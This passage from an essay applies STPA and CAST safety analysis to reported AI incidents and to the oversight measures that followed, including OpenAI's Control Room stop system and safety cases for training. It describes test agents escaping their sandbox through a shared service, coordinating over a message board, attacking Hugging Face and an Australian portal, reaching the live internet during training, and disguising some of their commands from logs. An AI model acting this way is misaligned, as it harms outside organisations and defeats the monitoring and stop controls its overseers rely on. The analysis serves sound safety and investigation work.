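
Sorting these facts into STPA's categories takes some interpretation, especially in the row on process models, because the companies seldom say what their staff believed.

| | Hugging Face, July | Anthropic's tests, April to July | Training run, 20 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Agents under test must have no connection outside the permitted list | Test environments must have no internet connection | A model in training must have no live internet access |
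| Controllers | Staff on call; the leaders in charge of incident response | Anthropic and Irregular | The automatic stop; the human reviewer |
| Probable process model | The activity was part of the test; later, the repairs had closed the way out | The environment was offline | The run would stop automatically if it had to |
| Missing or late feedback | What the staff on call knew about the message board did not reach the leaders | Nothing showed that the connection was open | Nothing clearly showed that the automatic stop had failed |
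| Delay | 23 days from the alert of 27 June to containment | About three months from the earliest incident to its discovery | About 2 hours 50 minutes from contact to stop |

The July case contains two unsafe control actions. On 27 June nobody gave the command to stop, and on 7 July somebody gave the command to restart while a way out was still open. OpenAI reports that its incident response leaders did not know about the message board, or did not see its significance, when they dealt with the shared service's crash in early July, although on-call staff had identified the board more than a week earlier. More sensors would not have helped much, since the company already had the information.

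OpenAI does not explain why the staff on call let the run continue. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an alarm that detects attacks will go off during a normal run. Such an alarm is of little use unless somebody has written down in advance which activity belongs to the test, such as attacking the assigned target, and which does not, such as scanning the company's network.

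The September reviewer was in much the same position as pilots who have armed the autobrake and expect it to act. When the automatic stop didn't trigger, the reviewer may even have taken that as evidence that the run was acceptable. If so, the broken stop did more harm than having none, because it also gave the reviewer a false belief.

Anthropic could easily have got the missing feedback by running the kind of test from inside the sandbox that the worked analysis calls for. But two organisations shared the job, and each may have assumed that the other had closed the connection. The word "misunderstanding" is too vague to show whether they had ever agreed who would check.

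Companies also need to check that commands to shut models down have worked. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that everything using the research model's family was off, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that a command has taken effect because somebody gave it.

Warnings to outsiders also came late. Mediafax describes a separate incident on 18 June, in which an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into an Australian health-services portal without permission. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. If a constraint had required the company to warn the owner within a fixed number of hours when prevention failed, someone would at least have had to set a deadline.

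### CAST and the unanswered questions

Leveson also developed a companion method for investigating accidents, called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). The investigator draws the control structure as it existed at the time of the accident. For each controller, which may be a person or a program, the investigator asks what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable given the information available. The investigator then looks for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication between teams or rules that nobody updated, and recommends changes.

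The question about what seemed reasonable is meant to limit hindsight, such as the judgment that the staff on call "failed to stop the run" on 27 June. A CAST investigator would want to know what the staff had been instructed to do, how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless, what losses stopping the run would have caused, and whether they had the authority to stop it. The answers lead to different remedies, since better training would not help if the staff had no authority to stop the run.

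Neither OpenAI's technical report nor METR's investigation is a CAST analysis. OpenAI's report reconstructs in great detail what the agents did but gives the human decisions a few sentences each. The company says it is reviewing its own response separately. METR's terms of reference excluded that response, so the inquiry produced no independent account of it.

METR called for more structured inquiries around the end of July, before either report came out. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. Investigators would mainly ask what "motives" led a model to misbehave and how training and deployment produced them. A CAST investigator would treat these as questions about one controller, the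 model, and would ask similar questions about the engineers, the managers and perhaps the regulators.

The July attack shows why such an inquiry should include the model's process model, because the agents attacked another company partly out of a false belief about how OpenAI would score them. Telling agents how the scorer works, or giving them a way to report that a task is impossible, might have removed much of the reason for the attack. OpenAI would also have needed to close the agents' way out of isolation.

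An investigator also has to judge whether the records are accurate. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents successfully disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders see. These statements may concern different records, which is worth checking before relying on either. METR also had so much material that it left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

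### What an earlier STPA would have listed

Researchers published some predictions before the incidents. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett named internet access and collaboration with other models as hazards. In June 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, Carlucci and colleagues published an analysis of a coding agent. They concentrated on a stop that comes too late, which fits the September run fairly well.

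This counts for more than a claim made afterwards, because hindsight can't have influenced it. But a late stop is so general that almost any serious incident would match it. Carlucci and colleagues were analysing a coding agent, and they did not predict which control would fail or when.

An analyst working on OpenAI's test environment in the spring of 2026 would probably have found the route through the shared service, at least in outline. Anyone who draws the sandbox has to draw an arrow to each service it can reach, and the obvious next step is to ask what else could travel along each arrow. The analyst would probably also have considered that nobody might give a stop command because an alarm looks routine, and that a repair might leave a second route open. At Anthropic, drawing two organisations above one test environment would have raised the question of who closes the connection. Checking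 the four types of unsafe control action leads fairly directly to the possibility that an automatic stop doesn't act.

Most diagrams would not have shown the 1,200 agents cooperating, because they would have had a single box labelled "model". Agents that share a service can pass messages through it, but an analyst who has drawn only one agent cannot show a message between two. Barrett and colleagues left groups of interacting agents out of their prompts. The false belief about the scorer would have been even harder to anticipate, because it arose from what the agents had read about the test.

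The right scenarios would also have been hard to pick out among dozens that never happened. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access, and the tests continued. A scenario listed in a table would probably not have alarmed managers more than the event itself.

An earlier analysis could still have helped by settling the decision in advance. If the rule had been to stop the run at any unlisted connection, the staff on call on 27 June would not have had to judge whether this one mattered, and they would have needed a reason to break the rule to continue. So STPA might have helped more by setting constraints like this one than by revealing causes.

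OpenAI reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may well be true, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying the attack, so the claim depends on hindsight. The September run was a fairer test. In that run, the monitor gave a prompt alert for the incident itself but underrated some related cases.

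### Safety cases for training

In June 2025, Mylius found that no frontier AI company had described a structured hazard analysis in detail. A year later, Carlucci and colleagues could draw on risk reports and system cards, but they still had to assemble the control structure themselves and found that several duties had no named owner. Since then, OpenAI has published considerably more about how it controls its models, mostly in response to the incidents.

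A safety case, an idea borrowed from older industries, is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). On 28 September, a week after the chatbot incident, OpenAI proposed extending the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Its proposed guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they may not become as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

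A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough, whereas STPA is a method for finding ways in which it might not be. Someone who writes a safety case without looking for these can easily base it on an assumption that nobody has tried to disprove.

OpenAI says its safety case for the run of 20 September "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did detect the contact in this run, but detecting it did not stop anything. OpenAI's summary of the safety case includes a barrier and a source of feedback, but nothing about who or what would act on the feedback. STPA users look for this gap in step two, when they check that every controller has both information and a command to give.

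An analyst could use the loss scenarios to decide what evidence the safety case needs. For the claim that the model has no internet access, the evidence might be the results of repeated attempts to reach the internet by a team that receives a bonus for succeeding. For the claim that somebody will stop the run, it might be response times in unannounced drills.

### Four layers and a stop command

In August, OpenAI had already changed its rules on stopping runs. Under its plan, monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Once paged, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

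This places the burden of proof better than on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. But the September run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the new rule covered that alert, staff exceeded its time limit by about two hours, less than a month after OpenAI published it. If it didn't, the rule's definition of a severe alert was too narrow, because it excluded an agent on the live internet.

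On 18 November, OpenAI described its protections as a set of layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* names four:

- alignment, so that the model is less inclined to misbehave
- sandboxing, which limits what it can reach
- safeguards that block dangerous actions
- monitoring of what it does

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the post, says OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models. OpenAI no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training, and it enforces this with several separate barriers. Once a model is in internal use, staff may give it access to the internet and to the company's messages and code, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring.

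The layers give less protection than one would expect from their number. In July, OpenAI had turned off the blocking safeguards for the test, training had made the agents more inclined to look for workarounds, and the on-call staff did not act on the alarm they received, which left only the sandbox. A company testing a model's ability to attack will always have to switch off some of the safeguards that block attacks, because otherwise it would only measure the safeguards. It therefore needs to check before each test which layers are working.

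OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room to stop models quickly, as The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes. Each research job has its own identity, and the software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before the model produces output. When someone stops a job, Control Room refuses the next request. The software keeps each permission for a short time before requesting another, so stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds. A second model monitors frontier models during training and can order a stop by itself. Any job that runs a model as an agent also needs an approved safety justification.

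This supplies the stop command that the invented company in the worked analysis lacked. Unlike the September arrangements, it doesn't depend on each research team having built its own. If Control Room itself breaks down, all requests to the models fail until it recovers, so work stops instead of silently continuing without a working stop command. OpenAI applied this first to frontier research and planned to extend it to the rest within days.

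The 35 seconds begin when a person or system decides to stop the run, and most of the delay in September came before that decision. Letting the monitor decide means that a confused reviewer can't delay the stop, but the monitor may still rate some alerts too low. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports a simpler rule for training, under which work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This rule leaves little to interpret and is close to the constraint an STPA would have produced.

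Control Room will also give researchers a reason to avoid it, because every false alarm now stops someone's research and a breakdown stops everyone's. Researchers with a deadline will ask for exceptions or look for ways to run models outside the system. OpenAI seems to have anticipated this, since it continually checks for models that bypass Control Room. Someone should also count the exceptions.

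### Hazard analysis in public documents

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who follow the Code must now do something close to hazard analysis. They must use a structured process to identify systemic risks and develop scenarios of how each could come about, but they can choose the technique. Loss scenarios from an STPA could meet this requirement, but so could a much looser list that a few experts wrote quickly.

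In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit the Code and California's frontier AI law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models and also some internal ones, with respect to the risk that they get around oversight. Covering internal models matters because the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be released.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Reliable feedback is a sensible place to start, but developers also need a threshold for stopping a model, because on 20 September OpenAI's monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes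 and the run still continued for hours.

Companies still learn about many hazards by running into them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried a model built for long tasks and saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and restored limited access with closer monitoring. This approach is reasonable when the failures are small, but it works badly for a failure that does serious damage the first time.

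No AI laboratory appears to have published an STPA of one of its own models. Google has described using the method on its internal services, but these are very different from a frontier model. A laboratory could have done an analysis and kept it private, since a detailed list of ways to defeat its controls would help attackers and might expose it to legal risk.

Some of OpenAI's new measures look like the results of such an analysis. For example, the August plan includes controls to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI found this measure through a systematic search or was closing the route that the agents had just used. The difference matters because the next incident may take another route. A company could help outsiders judge this by publishing its control structure, including the people and programs that can stop a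 run and the information each receives, while keeping the loss scenarios confidential.
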